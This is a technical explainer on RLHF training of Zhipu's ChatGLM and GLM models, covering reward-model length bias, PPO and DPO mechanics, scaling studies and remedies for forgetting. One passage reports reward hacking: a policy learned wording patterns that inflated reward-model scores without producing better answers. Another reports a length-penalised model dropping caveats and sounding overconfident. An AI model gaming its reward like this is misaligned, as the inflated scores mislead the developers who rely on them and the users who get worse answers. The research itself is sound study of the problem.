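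Zhipu's 6B model, at 59% accuracy, is within the range that a rule based only on length can reach, and the 32B model is slightly above it. Hou and colleagues don't report how accurate always picking the longer answer would be on their test set, although this would be quick to calculate. The training accuracy could be better evidence, but they don't say which data they used to measure it. If the data was balanced, the length rule would get only 50%, and most of the 32B model's 68% would have to come from something else.

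Splitting the test by length would also help. Zhao and colleagues did this for a standard reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B. Its overall accuracy was 70.1%, but it was right 80.7% of the time when people preferred the longer answer and only 56.9% of the time when they preferred the shorter one.

### How long the answers became

If the reward model still overvalued length, training a policy against it should produce longer answers. Hou and colleagues report the average answer length before and after this training. The percentages below are recalculated from their token counts.

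| Model | SFT | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 255.3 | 427.5 (+67%) | 237.4 (−7%) |
| ChatGLM-32B | 305.6 | 410.9 (+34%) | 379.6 (+24%) |

The paper reports that the 32B model's answers became 32.6% longer after DPO and 22.9% longer after PPO, which don't quite match its token counts. Both percentages would fit an SFT average of about 309 tokens, so they may come from a slightly different measurement. More importantly, Hou and colleagues say all the trained models gave longer answers than the SFT model, but their table shows that the 6B model's answers became about 18 tokens shorter after PPO.

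This exception makes the results harder to explain by length bias alone, because a reward model that strongly favoured long answers should have pushed both model sizes in the same direction. The paper doesn't say whether the 6B policy was trained with the 6B or the 32B reward model, or whether the run was repeated, so the difference could have several causes. The KL penalty may also have kept the 6B model's answers closer to their original length.

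DPO lengthened answers more than PPO did at both model sizes. If the reward model tended to score long answers higher, the DPO training pairs that Zhipu built from its scores would also have favoured long answers. Hou and colleagues note that PPO performed better than DPO overall while giving shorter answers, and infer that its answers were less redundant.

An increase of 24% is modest compared with some other results. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment, PPO with a standard reward model raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230, and nearly all of the gain in reward came from the extra length. They also tried replacing the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, the simulated panel preferred the resulting answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the length-only reward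 did slightly better than the learned one, 64% to 63%.

Some of the extra tokens in Zhipu's answers may well have been useful, since a more detailed itinerary can be a better one. Length alone doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding. But the extra length complicates Zhipu's automatic evaluation, because GPT-4, which judged the answers, tends to rate longer ones higher. Comparing SFT and PPO answers of similar length would have shown how much of the improvement remained.

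### Later research on length bias

Researchers still balance training samples by length, but often combine this with other measures. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025), for example, describes a reward model trained on length-balanced samples with a length penalty in the loss. The penalty is based on the assumption that every extra token is worth the same amount, which is too simple.

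Zhao and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's score from an answer's length alone. They then continue training the reward model to match the human labels while making its scores as uncorrelated as possible with the small network's predictions. They alternate between training the two models so that the small network can capture any remaining length bias. Its predicted scores rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct long answers too much or short ones too little.

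For the Qwen2.5-7B reward model, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where the shorter answer had won, and fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the longer one had won. Overall accuracy hardly moved, at 69.8%. When the researchers used the corrected reward model to label pairs for DPO, the average answer shrank from 254 tokens to 174, and the DPO-trained model's length-adjusted win rate against the SFT model rose from 58.6% to 62.2%.

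Cai and colleagues argue that a reward model should still consider length, because users sometimes ask for a particular length. Their method keeps the answer fixed and changes the request. For example, if annotators preferred a 300-word Beijing itinerary, the reward model has to score it higher for the original request than for the same request with "in 150 words or less" added. If annotators rejected a 400-word itinerary, the model has to score it higher when the request asks for 300 words or more, which the answer satisfies, than for the original request. Because both sides of each comparison contain the same answer, the model can't succeed by favoring long or short answers and has to compare the length with what the user asked for.

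On a test set that GPT-4o had rewritten to remove the advantage of longer answers, standard reward models were right 54% to 61% of the time, while those trained with the new method were right 70% to 73% of the time. With only one of the two kinds of added comparison, accuracy dropped back to about the standard level. In a PPO experiment, the method cut the average answer length by more than half compared with a standard reward model. The win rate against the starting model rose from 40.3% to 49.3%, so PPO no longer made the answers clearly worse, but it didn't improve them either. The method roughly doubles the number of training pairs, and the researchers tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

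*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answer pairs instead of discarding some to balance the data. Some rewrites changed an answer's length but kept its meaning, and others changed the content but kept the length. The researchers sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and had a reward model score the original and rewritten versions. In 47% of the pairs, changing only the length reversed the model's choice in most of the comparisons. Apparently correct predictions can therefore often depend on length, though the figure would presumably be lower for a random sample.

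Training the reward model on the rewritten pairs produced a better policy, with a length-adjusted win rate of 37.2%, up from 19.0%, and answers about 45% shorter. The reward model itself remained weak, however. On human comparisons in which people had chosen a clearly shorter answer, it had usually favored the longer one, and its accuracy rose only from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is about chance.

Developers can also limit answer length during reinforcement learning. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A version that rescales the rewards to discourage unnecessary length kept the average at 1,178 tokens, while the model's score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

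None of these methods has eliminated the bias. In the tests for *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), even the least biased reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.468 with length. Reducing the bias can also make answers worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token. At the highest penalty, the average answer fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty caused neither change. One likely reason is that caveats add length, so a model penalized for length drops them, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly.

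Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of stored answers can reliably detect such a shift, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer, so developers have to train a policy and examine what it writes. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without creating or strengthening another. Zhipu measured the length of its policies' answers after training but didn't report whether the answers had become more confident or more heavily formatted.

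## Training the chat model against the reward

Zhipu's reward model agreed with people on about 65% of test comparisons, and the company used it to train the chat model. Hou and colleagues tried both PPO and DPO, but PPO took far more engineering and computing power than DPO.

### How ChatGLM's PPO stage worked

Before training began, the team removed prompts that offered the policy little to learn. The model answered each prompt K times, the reward model scored the answers, and the team kept the prompt only if the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) reached a threshold, ε. If four Beijing itineraries score 1, 2, 2 and 7, their variance is 5.5. Four nearly identical answers to "What is the capital of France?" might score 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, a variance of 0.005, so the team would remove that prompt. The paper doesn't give K or ε.

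This filter depends on how well the reward model can distinguish good responses from bad ones. If it gives a correct proof and a flawed one similar scores, the prompt looks uninformative. Hou and colleagues say that their reward model suited creative writing better than mathematics and logic, and that it had trouble identifying errors in code. The filter may therefore have removed useful prompts in those subjects, but the paper doesn't break down the removals by task.

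Training then ran for about 600 to 800 iterations, each with four steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts. To keep the answers varied, it picks each token at random from the likeliest candidates, which together make up 90% of the probability.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. The training program subtracts the KL penalty from the score.
4. PPO updates the policy, and also the critic that predicts the rewards.

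The third step uses this formula:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

- x is the prompt and y is the answer that the policy has just written.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes exactly this answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model does.
- β sets the strength of the penalty.
- R(x, y) is the reward that PPO tries to increase.

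Suppose an itinerary of 300 tokens scores 3, and training has made each of its tokens 1% more probable. Multiplying 1.01 by itself 300 times gives about 20, so the policy is 20 times as likely as the SFT model to write this exact itinerary. The natural log of 20 is about 3. With a β of 0.1, the program deducts 0.3 from the score, and the final reward is 2.7. An answer that the policy has become less likely to write gets a small bonus, because the log is negative, but the average of the log over all the answers the policy might write is the KL divergence, which is never below zero. Hou and colleagues don't report the β they used.

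*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty also keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, so that the reward model does not have to score unfamiliar text. The paper adds that the penalty encourages the policy to keep exploring and not settle early on one way of answering.

The reward model scores only the whole answer, so in the last step PPO has to estimate how much each part contributed. It uses the critic, which predicts the final reward from the text written so far. If the prediction jumps after the paragraph that brings the trip under budget, PPO makes the tokens in that paragraph more likely. PPO also caps each change. With a cap of 20%, making a good token more than 20% likelier than it was when the policy wrote it brings no further benefit until the policy generates new answers. At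 each training step, Zhipu also trained on a few human-written answers to preserve abilities learned during SFT.

### The reference reward

To keep PPO from relying on the absolute level of the scores, Hou and colleagues generated and stored one reference answer to each prompt before training. During PPO, they subtracted its score from that of the new answer:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − r(x, stored answer) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

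Here is an invented example with two prompts, ignoring the KL penalty:

| Prompt | Score of new answer | Score of stored answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about autumn | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Solve an algebra problem | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The score differences reflect that the algebra answer is better than the stored one and the poem is worse than the stored poem, even though the poem has the higher raw score. Hou and colleagues argue that comparing answers this way also suits a reward model that learned from comparisons.

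PPO moves probability between possible answers to the same prompt, not between a poem and an algebra answer. Making one poem more likely therefore takes probability from other poems. Subtracting 9 from every poem's score leaves their order and the gaps between them unchanged.

The mathematics of the basic policy gradient, the calculation on which PPO builds, confirms this. Let ∇ stand for the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters increases a quantity fastest. Training follows the average of R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) over the policy's answers. If the program subtracts a constant b from every reward for a prompt, the average changes by

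b × Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = b × ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b × ∇1 = 0

where Σ adds up all possible answers. The probabilities always sum to 1, and no change to the parameters can alter that, so the constant drops out. Zheng and colleagues state the general result: subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient the same but changes its variance.

The change in variance can be large. Suppose the policy can write only two poems, A and B, and is equally likely to write either. Poem A scores 9 and poem B scores 7. The push towards A is half the reward when the policy writes A, and minus half the reward when it writes B.

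| Reward | Push towards A when the policy writes A | Push towards A when it writes B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | +4.5 | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| Score minus 8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

With raw scores, training makes the worse poem more likely every time the policy writes it, and favours A only on average over many attempts. After subtraction, every attempt moves the policy towards A. In the basic method, subtraction leaves the average update exactly the same. This is not exact for PPO, which caps its updates and relies on an imperfect critic, but the reference reward should still work mainly by reducing noise.

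But PPO's critic already reduces noise in a similar way, so subtracting a stored score should help most at the start of training, before the critic has learned that poems tend to score higher than algebra.

The score of a single stored answer is also a rather noisy baseline. As long as the new and stored answers come from the same distribution, the difference between their scores has twice the variance of the difference between a new score and the true average. Zhipu had already generated and scored K answers per prompt for its filter, so it could have used their average score as the baseline with little extra computation.

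Subtraction also doesn't correct for differences in the spread of rewards. If poems score between −10 and 10 and algebra answers between −1 and 1, poems will still dominate the updates. Rescaling the rewards would fix this, but Hou and colleagues didn't normalize rewards or advantages because they found training stable without it.

Hou and colleagues tested the reference reward by training the 32B model with and without it, keeping the other settings the same. The reward improved similarly in both runs. They credit the method with stabilizing training because the reward began near zero, an effect they also saw in the training loss. But the reward starts near zero because the method subtracts the stored answer's reward from the new answer's, and both answers initially come from almost the same model.

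The paper reports that the KL divergence rose much less *without* the reference reward, and that this run stayed closer to the SFT model "as expected", which is harder to reconcile with greater stability. A method that steadies training should reduce drift, so the paper may have swapped the two runs. If the sentence is correct, the reference reward produced a similar gain in reward but with more drift. The paper doesn't compare the quality of the two finished models or report repeated runs. The theory of baselines therefore supports the reference reward more than this experiment does, although the paper presents a substantial improvement in stability as one of its main lessons.

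### DPO and rejection sampling

DPO needs no scores during training. For each answer, let g(y) = log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), which measures how much more likely the answer has become since SFT. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β g(preferred) − β g(rejected))

This is the reward model's loss with β g(y) in place of the score. At the start of training, g is zero for both answers and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes 20 times as likely and the rejected one a twentieth as likely, their g values are about 3 and −3. With a β of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.44.

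Zhipu built its preference pairs from the reward model's scores. If four itineraries score 1, 2, 2 and 7, the team can pair the last with the first. But the policy then learns from predicted preferences, including any mistakes in them. Choosing pairs with a large score gap should reduce the number of wrong labels, but it won't help where the reward model scores the worse response much higher, for example because it overvalues length.

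Rejection sampling is simpler still. The model writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the best one. In the itinerary example, only the plan that scored 7 would enter the training data, whereas DPO would also use a worse plan as an example of what to avoid. Hou and colleagues published no results for rejection sampling. On AlignBench, PPO beat DPO by only 0.07 points out of 10 for the 32B model.

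A later result from ByteDance makes the lack of a rejection-sampling baseline more regrettable. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that ByteDance's RLHF-trained models only matched a much simpler procedure, drawing five answers from the SFT model and keeping the one the reward model ranked highest. The training was still worthwhile because it saved users from waiting for five answers every time, but it added little beyond what the SFT model could already write.

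### What PPO cost

Running PPO on a 32B model took at least 8 or 16 servers, each with eight A100 graphics processors (GPUs), for two to three days, or roughly 3,100 to 9,200 GPU-hours. This is partly because PPO needs four models at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and an unchanged copy of the SFT model for the KL penalty. If each has 32 billion parameters stored in two bytes apiece, the parameters alone take up 256 gigabytes, too much for three of Zhipu's 80-gigabyte GPUs to hold.

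Generating the answers usually took more than 80% of the training time, so speeding up generation could shorten training more than speeding up the updates could.

Because PPO requires the model to generate answers, Zhipu also avoided pipeline parallelism, in which each GPU holds some of the network's layers and passes its results to the next GPU. This method works well in pre-training, SFT and DPO, which process large batches of finished text. But a model generates text one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer before the next can begin. An answer can require hundreds or thousands of these passes, and some GPUs sit idle during each one. For PPO, Zhipu used only data parallelism, which gives different prompts to different copies of the model, and tensor parallelism, which divides individual calculations among GPUs.

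Later systems reduced the idle time by letting generation and training overlap. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used one set of GPUs to write answers continuously while another updated the policy. After each update, the first set received the new parameters and continued its unfinished answers with them, so part of an answer may come from an older version of the policy. The researchers got the best results when training could run up to eight steps ahead of generation. This method needed much less computing power than a more conventional arrangement to reach about the same final performance.

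### The 2024 scaling study

PPO takes a lot of compute, so it matters whether using more produces a better model. To test this, Hou and colleagues trained more than 20 models for *Does RLHF Scale?* (December 2024). They varied the number of answers per prompt, the amount of data, and the sizes of the policy and reward models, which had about 9, 32 or 200 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used the 9B version of GLM-4.

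After ChatGLM-RLHF, the researchers changed their method to use a single reward model for both human preferences and reasoning. For preference pairs, they kept the loss based on the gap between the two answers' scores. For mathematics and code, they labelled each answer right or wrong and trained the model to predict the label. About 40% of the data was general chat, 30% was mathematics and 30% was code.

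The policy now wrote several answers to each prompt, and the training program compared them with each other instead of with a stored reference answer. It subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2, 2 and 7 become −0.85, −0.43, −0.43 and 1.71. This corrects for differences in spread, which the reference reward did not correct, but it can also magnify trivial differences. Scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so the program treats a gap that is probably noise as a strong preference.

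Training without a critic was less stable, and the team suspected that negative rewards were the cause. Making an answer less likely doesn't determine which answers become more likely in its place, and those may be odd. So the researchers multiplied negative rewards by a constant below 1. They don't report its value, but with 0.5, for example, the four rewards would become −0.43, −0.21, −0.21 and 1.71. Unlike subtracting a baseline, this changes the training objective. The rewards no longer average zero, so training somewhat reinforces the kinds of answers the policy already gives.

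The next table shows the 9B policy's average scores on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics (MATH and GSM8K), science (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench) and general knowledge (MMLU). The SFT model averaged 50.7.

| Reward model | Answers per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 9B | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

With four answers per prompt and the 9B reward model, PPO added 1.6 points to the average score. Quadrupling the number of answers added another 0.7, while switching to the larger reward model added 1.2. Doing both brought the total gain to 2.9 points. Some scores fell even though the average rose. MMLU, for example, dropped from 71.4 after SFT to 69.4 in the most compute-intensive PPO run. Across the tests, most of the improvement came from going from one answer to four, and the gains leveled off between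 8 and 16. Hou and colleagues recommend four or eight answers per prompt.

AlignBench scores dropped markedly at 16 answers. The researchers had left out the benchmark's mathematics and Chinese reasoning questions to focus on general preferences, so it was the test closest to the original purpose of the ChatGLM-RLHF system. More computing power improved the policy's mathematics but could make its ordinary chat worse.

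The extra answers themselves may not have produced the gains. The researchers kept the number of updates constant, so a run with 16 answers per prompt also learned from 16 times as much text as a run with one. Khatri and colleagues later separated the two factors on mathematics problems by testing 8, 16, 24 and 32 answers per prompt and reducing the number of prompts to keep the total number of answers the same. The results hardly changed. However, they didn't test fewer than eight answers per prompt, where Zhipu saw most of its improvement. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) similarly reports that the average training curve was nearly the same for two group sizes.

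Training on more prompts didn't help much either. Over a run with more than 200,000 prompts, the reward rose steadily, but scores on tests such as MATH and LiveCodeBench improved quickly at first and then barely improved.

Performance was limited both by the reward model's knowledge and by the policy, which had not learned to reliably produce solutions as good as those the reward model could identify. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of several answers, performance on reasoning tests improved much more than it did after PPO with the same number of answers.

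With a 32B reward model, RLHF improved the average reasoning score by 4.4% for the 9B policy but only 1.9% for the 200B policy. Hou and colleagues describe this as inverse scaling, though a smaller gain doesn't mean a worse final model. The 200B policy may have gained less because larger models usually start with higher scores and have less room to improve, or because a 32B reward model may miss subtle errors by a policy six times its size. The researchers point to inaccurate rewards as a possible reason why RLHF scaled so much less well than pre-training.

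PPO and GRPO achieved similar final results in all these comparisons but behaved differently during training. PPO's reward rose more steadily. GRPO moved further from the SFT model and lengthened the answers more, but usually preserved MMLU performance better. GRPO doesn't require training a critic, as PPO does, so similar results are a good reason to switch. Zhipu later used GRPO for reasoning in GLM-4.5.

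### Scaling with checkable rewards

The 2024 study rewarded the policy based on a model's prediction of whether its answer was correct, even for mathematics. Later work shows that this choice mattered.

At ByteDance, Shen and colleagues first ran into the same problem as Zhipu on a larger scale. They added five million prompts to their original one million, and performance didn't improve. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference, giving 0.5 if the two were equally good. About 90% of the new prompts got scores above 0.5, but when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references. The policy had learned patterns of wording that raised its score.

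Mathematics and coding scores kept rising throughout the same run. For these tasks, the system compared answers with known solutions or ran the code. Programs that check answers directly resisted reward hacking best, followed by a judge model given the correct solution. A judge given only the SFT model's best attempt did worst. The researchers then trained on mathematics and coding first, and kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of new prompts, where exploitation was least common. This beat their original recipe at both model sizes tested, about 25 and 150 billion parameters.

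Khatri and colleagues studied checkable rewards much more extensively, using over 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and measured how often it solved problems held out from training. Performance followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial success rate, C is the computing power used so far, and A is the ceiling that the success rate would approach with unlimited training. M is the computing power needed to achieve half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 30%, A is 60% and B is 2. The model reaches 45% after using M, 57% after three times as much, and just under 60% after nine times as much.

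The returns still diminish, as in Zhipu's study, but developers can predict them. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and when they continued the run to 100,000, the results closely matched the forecast. That run used at least ten times as many GPU-hours as Zhipu's 32B PPO training, on much newer hardware.

Their experiments also show that a plateau can come from the method rather than from reinforcement learning. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe. The added precision made little difference to the 8B model in the finished recipe, where other changes had already made training more robust.

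Other research supports Zhipu's idea of filtering prompts. Khatri and colleagues got better results when, throughout training, they ignored prompts whose answers all received the same reward and permanently dropped those the policy had learned to solve at least 90% of the time. Zhipu filtered its prompts before training, so it couldn't remove those that became too easy later.

The finding that larger policies benefit less has not held up as a general rule. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, a mixture-of-experts model much larger than the 8B model had a far higher performance ceiling, and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. They compared final performance, whereas Zhipu measured the gain over SFT, so both results could be true. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) contradicts Zhipu's finding more directly. Among models with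 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones learned faster and more smoothly, and the gaps widened as training went on, though all three models are smaller than Zhipu's smallest policy. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites similar evidence from mathematics, where larger Qwen2.5 models, up to 14 billion parameters, learned more from each sample.

How much a model benefits from reinforcement learning also depends on its earlier training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess. They pre-trained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, then used GRPO to train them on puzzles with known solutions. Models with more pre-training started out stronger and improved faster, and a small experiment with a mathematics model showed the same pattern. As the total budget grew, the best share to spend on reinforcement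 learning also rose, from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model.

The chess models became much better at solving a puzzle on the first attempt. But for all except the smallest, the chance of finding at least one solution in 16 attempts barely changed and sometimes fell slightly. Much of the improvement came from more consistently solving puzzles that the models could already solve occasionally, although on some hard puzzles they began choosing correct moves that they had almost never chosen before.

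*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that in Craftax, a video game used to test learning algorithms, the best achievable performance for a given amount of computing power doesn't follow one simple law throughout training. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) recommends asking whether a change raises the limit on a model's performance or only helps the model reach that limit faster. It lists the training data and the accuracy of the checker among the factors that can raise the limit, and the number of sampled answers among those that mainly affect speed.

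## Preventing the loss of abilities learned earlier

RLHF improved ChatGLM's answers overall but made the model worse at a few things it had already learned. SFT had taught it to introduce itself as ChatGLM, but after RLHF it answered "who are you?" by calling itself "an AI assistant". It also began to produce invalid JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. Hou and colleagues call this capability forgetting and note that earlier studies had paid it little attention.

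Most people chatting with the model would hardly notice either fault, but a program that reads its output may fail if the JSON is missing a single bracket. Hou and colleagues describe JSON as crucial for practical tasks such as extracting answers from text.

### Why the reward model and KL penalty didn't prevent it

Hou and colleagues suggest two causes: the SFT and RLHF data cover different abilities, and the reward model may be unable to evaluate such fine details.

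The reward model learned from choices between whole answers. Suppose a user asks for the details of a Beijing trip as JSON. One answer contains only the JSON, while the other opens with "Here is the data you asked for". Many annotators would prefer the second answer because it is friendlier, although it would break a program that expects only JSON. The answer "I am an AI assistant" is also true and polite, so an annotator has little reason to mark it down.

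Zhipu filtered out prompts whose answers received similar scores, which may have made this loss worse. The SFT model presumably answered "who are you?" in much the same way every time, so the filter may have removed that question. If it did, PPO never trained on the question, but every update still changed parameters that the answer depends on. The KL penalty couldn't prevent this, because it is calculated only on answers to the prompts used in training.

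The KL penalty is weak even when the training set includes JSON requests. Suppose the SFT model writes valid JSON 99% of the time and the policy only 80%, with no other differences. Invalid answers are then 20 times as likely under the policy, so with a β of 0.1 each one loses 0.3 points. Each valid answer gains 0.02, so the average deduction is about 0.04. If the friendly opening that breaks the JSON adds 0.5 to the score, using it more often raises the average score by about 0.1, more than twice the deduction. If only one prompt in 1,000 asks for JSON, the change adds about 0.0004 to the average KL divergence, too little for a developer to notice.

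### Adding human-written examples to PPO

Zhipu's remedy was to keep doing a little SFT during PPO. Each training step included a small number of human-written answers for particular tasks, and the program minimized a combined loss:

loss = −Σ R(x, y) − λ Σ log π(y\*|x\*)

The first sum covers the policy's own answers, y, and their rewards after the KL penalty. The second covers the human-written answers, y\*, to a separate set of prompts, x\*, and is the ordinary SFT loss. The weight λ sets how much the examples count. (Hou and colleagues write it as β, the letter they also use for the strength of the KL penalty.)

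One of these examples might ask for the details of the Beijing trip and give this answer:

`{"city": "Beijing", "days": 3, "budget": 5000}`

Suppose PPO has made the policy start with "Here" half the time, so that the opening bracket has a probability of 50%, while every later token in the example still has 99%. The loss is 0.69 for the bracket and 0.01 for each of the other tokens. Training adjusts each token in proportion to one minus its probability, so the adjustment is 50 times as large for the bracket as for any other token. A reward model gives the whole answer one score, which doesn't show which token was wrong.

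The right weight depends on how strongly the reward pulls the other way. Suppose each step contains one JSON request for PPO and one human-written JSON example, and the friendly opening again adds 0.5 to the reward. If p is the probability of starting with the bracket, and we ignore the KL penalty, training maximizes

0.5(1 − p) + λ log p

This is highest at p = 2λ, or at 1 if λ is above 0.5. Without the added loss, the policy would stop opening with the bracket. With a λ of 0.1, it would open correctly 20% of the time, and with 0.4, 80%. A very large λ would make the policy imitate, and perhaps memorize, a handful of examples and learn less of what PPO is supposed to teach. Hou and colleagues don't give the weight they used or the number of examples.

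The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model, including that model's mistakes, while the added loss trains it on examples of what a person considers correct. But developers can only write these examples for abilities they know are at risk. Zhipu could write them for the wrong name and the broken JSON because it had noticed both problems. The added loss would not protect an ability that nobody thought to check.

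OpenAI added a similar term to InstructGPT's training objective in 2022, after RLHF lowered the model's scores on public tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI's term raised the probability of ordinary pre-training text instead of chosen answers. This protects general language ability without anyone having to list the skills, but web pages and books contain few examples of an assistant giving its own name or replying only in JSON. Zhipu's narrower set of examples covers such behaviors directly.

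OpenAI also compared its remedy with a stronger KL penalty. The stronger penalty reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading-comprehension scores, while the pre-training term restored them with little reduction in reward. Zhipu published no comparable test. Hou and colleagues list the added loss among their four main lessons, but their ablations (experiments meant to isolate the effect of one part of a system) cover only answer length and the reference reward. They don't report how often the model produced invalid JSON with or without the loss, and some of the model's AlignBench category scores fell after RLHF. The case for Zhipu's version therefore depends on the reasoning behind the method and on OpenAI's results with different data.

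### Separate experts in GLM-4.5

Valid formatting became more important once Zhipu's models began to use tools, because a model calls a tool by writing its name and inputs in a fixed format. In JSON, code inside an input needs extra backslashes, so `print("hello")` becomes `print(\"hello\")`, and a long program can need hundreds of them. *GLM-4.5* instead puts inputs between tags, so the model can write most code unchanged. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the extra characters without making tool calls less successful.

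During reinforcement learning on agent tasks, a program also checked the format. If the model wrote an invalid tool call, the program stopped the attempt and gave it a reward of zero. This is a better safeguard than relying on a model of human preferences to detect errors such as a missing bracket, although it works only for faults that a program can detect.

The larger change was to train separate experts for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat. Each went through a small amount of SFT, then reinforcement learning. Training the chat expert could not damage the reasoning expert, because the two were separate models.

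The team combined the expert models through distillation. It collected millions of their answers, filtered them, and trained the base model on those that remained, with up to 128K tokens of context. The filters removed repetitive or cut-off answers, wrong answers to questions with known solutions, and tool calls that broke the rules. For subjective questions, the team used reward models to select which answers to keep.

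This arrangement should help prevent forgetting, although the report doesn't present it that way. The combined model learns all three kinds of task at the same time, so there is no long stage of training on one kind that could erode the others. The abilities can still conflict, because reasoning tasks benefit from long deliberation while small talk calls for a quick reply. The team therefore had to balance examples with and without written-out reasoning. The final model also went through General RL after the team combined the experts, which could weaken what it had learned.

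### The output-length experiment

*GLM-4.5* reports another kind of forgetting, which happens within reinforcement learning itself. Earlier research had recommended starting with a low limit on answer length and raising it in stages, which saves computing power because short answers take less of it to generate. The paper compares this approach with a limit of 64K tokens from the start. Both runs used a smaller experimental model that had already learned during SFT to write answers of up to 64K tokens.

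In the staged run, the average answer became shorter in the early stages and performance dropped. The run never fully recovered, even after the token limit reached 64K. The run that allowed 64K tokens throughout kept improving and finished higher, so the team recommends training at the full length in a single stage.

A likely explanation is that a low limit cuts off long solutions before they reach an answer. These solutions earn no reward even if their reasoning is sound, so training makes long solutions less likely. Raising the limit later doesn't necessarily bring them back, because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions the model still writes. The team had also removed the KL term, so nothing in the loss penalized the model for moving away from the longer answers it had learned in SFT.

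The team calls the loss irreversible, but the experiment shows only that it persisted through one run on one small model. Further SFT on long answers might have reversed it. The result also depends on the starting model, because one that had never learned to write 64K-token answers would have had less to lose from a lower limit.

### Cross-stage distillation in GLM-5

*GLM-5* describes a return to training one model in sequence, with SFT followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, then agent tasks, then general chat. The team acknowledges that training on one objective after another can gradually erode earlier abilities. To recover them, it added On-Policy Cross-Stage Distillation. According to the report's introduction, the team used this method throughout the sequence, but the detailed description places it at the end, after General RL.

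It works as follows:

1. The team saves a copy of the model at the end of each earlier stage. These copies become the teachers.
2. The training program draws prompts from the data on which each teacher trained, and mixes them in chosen proportions.
3. The current model, the student, writes an answer to each prompt.
4. The matching teacher reads the answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point.
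5. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher rates it more probable than the student does, and less likely if the teacher rates it less probable.

"On-policy" means the student model learns from its own answers. GLM-4.5's distillation instead trained the combined model on text written by the expert models, which might contain no examples of how to recover from the combined model's own typical mistakes.

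In place of GRPO's comparison with the group's average, known as the advantage, cross-stage distillation calculates a separate advantage for each token:

A(t) = log(π_teacher(y(t)|x, y(<t)) / π(y(t)|x, y(<t)))

Here y(t) is the token at position t, y(<t) is everything the student generated before it, and π is the student's probability. The program treats A(t) as a fixed number during the update.

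In the JSON request from earlier, suppose the student starts with "Here" half the time and with the bracket half the time, while the SFT teacher gives these tokens probabilities of 1% and 98%. If the student writes "Here", the advantage is log(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9, so training strongly discourages it. If it writes the bracket, the advantage is about 0.7. Where both models give a token the same probability, the advantage is zero and training leaves the student unchanged.

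Distillation gives each token in an answer its own advantage, whereas ordinary GRPO gives every token the same one. A 300-token answer therefore provides 300 judgements instead of one, which helps explain why the team expected to recover lost skills quickly. The student also doesn't need to answer each prompt many times to establish an average. The team used groups of 32 answers for reasoning, but one answer per prompt and a batch size of 1,024 for distillation.

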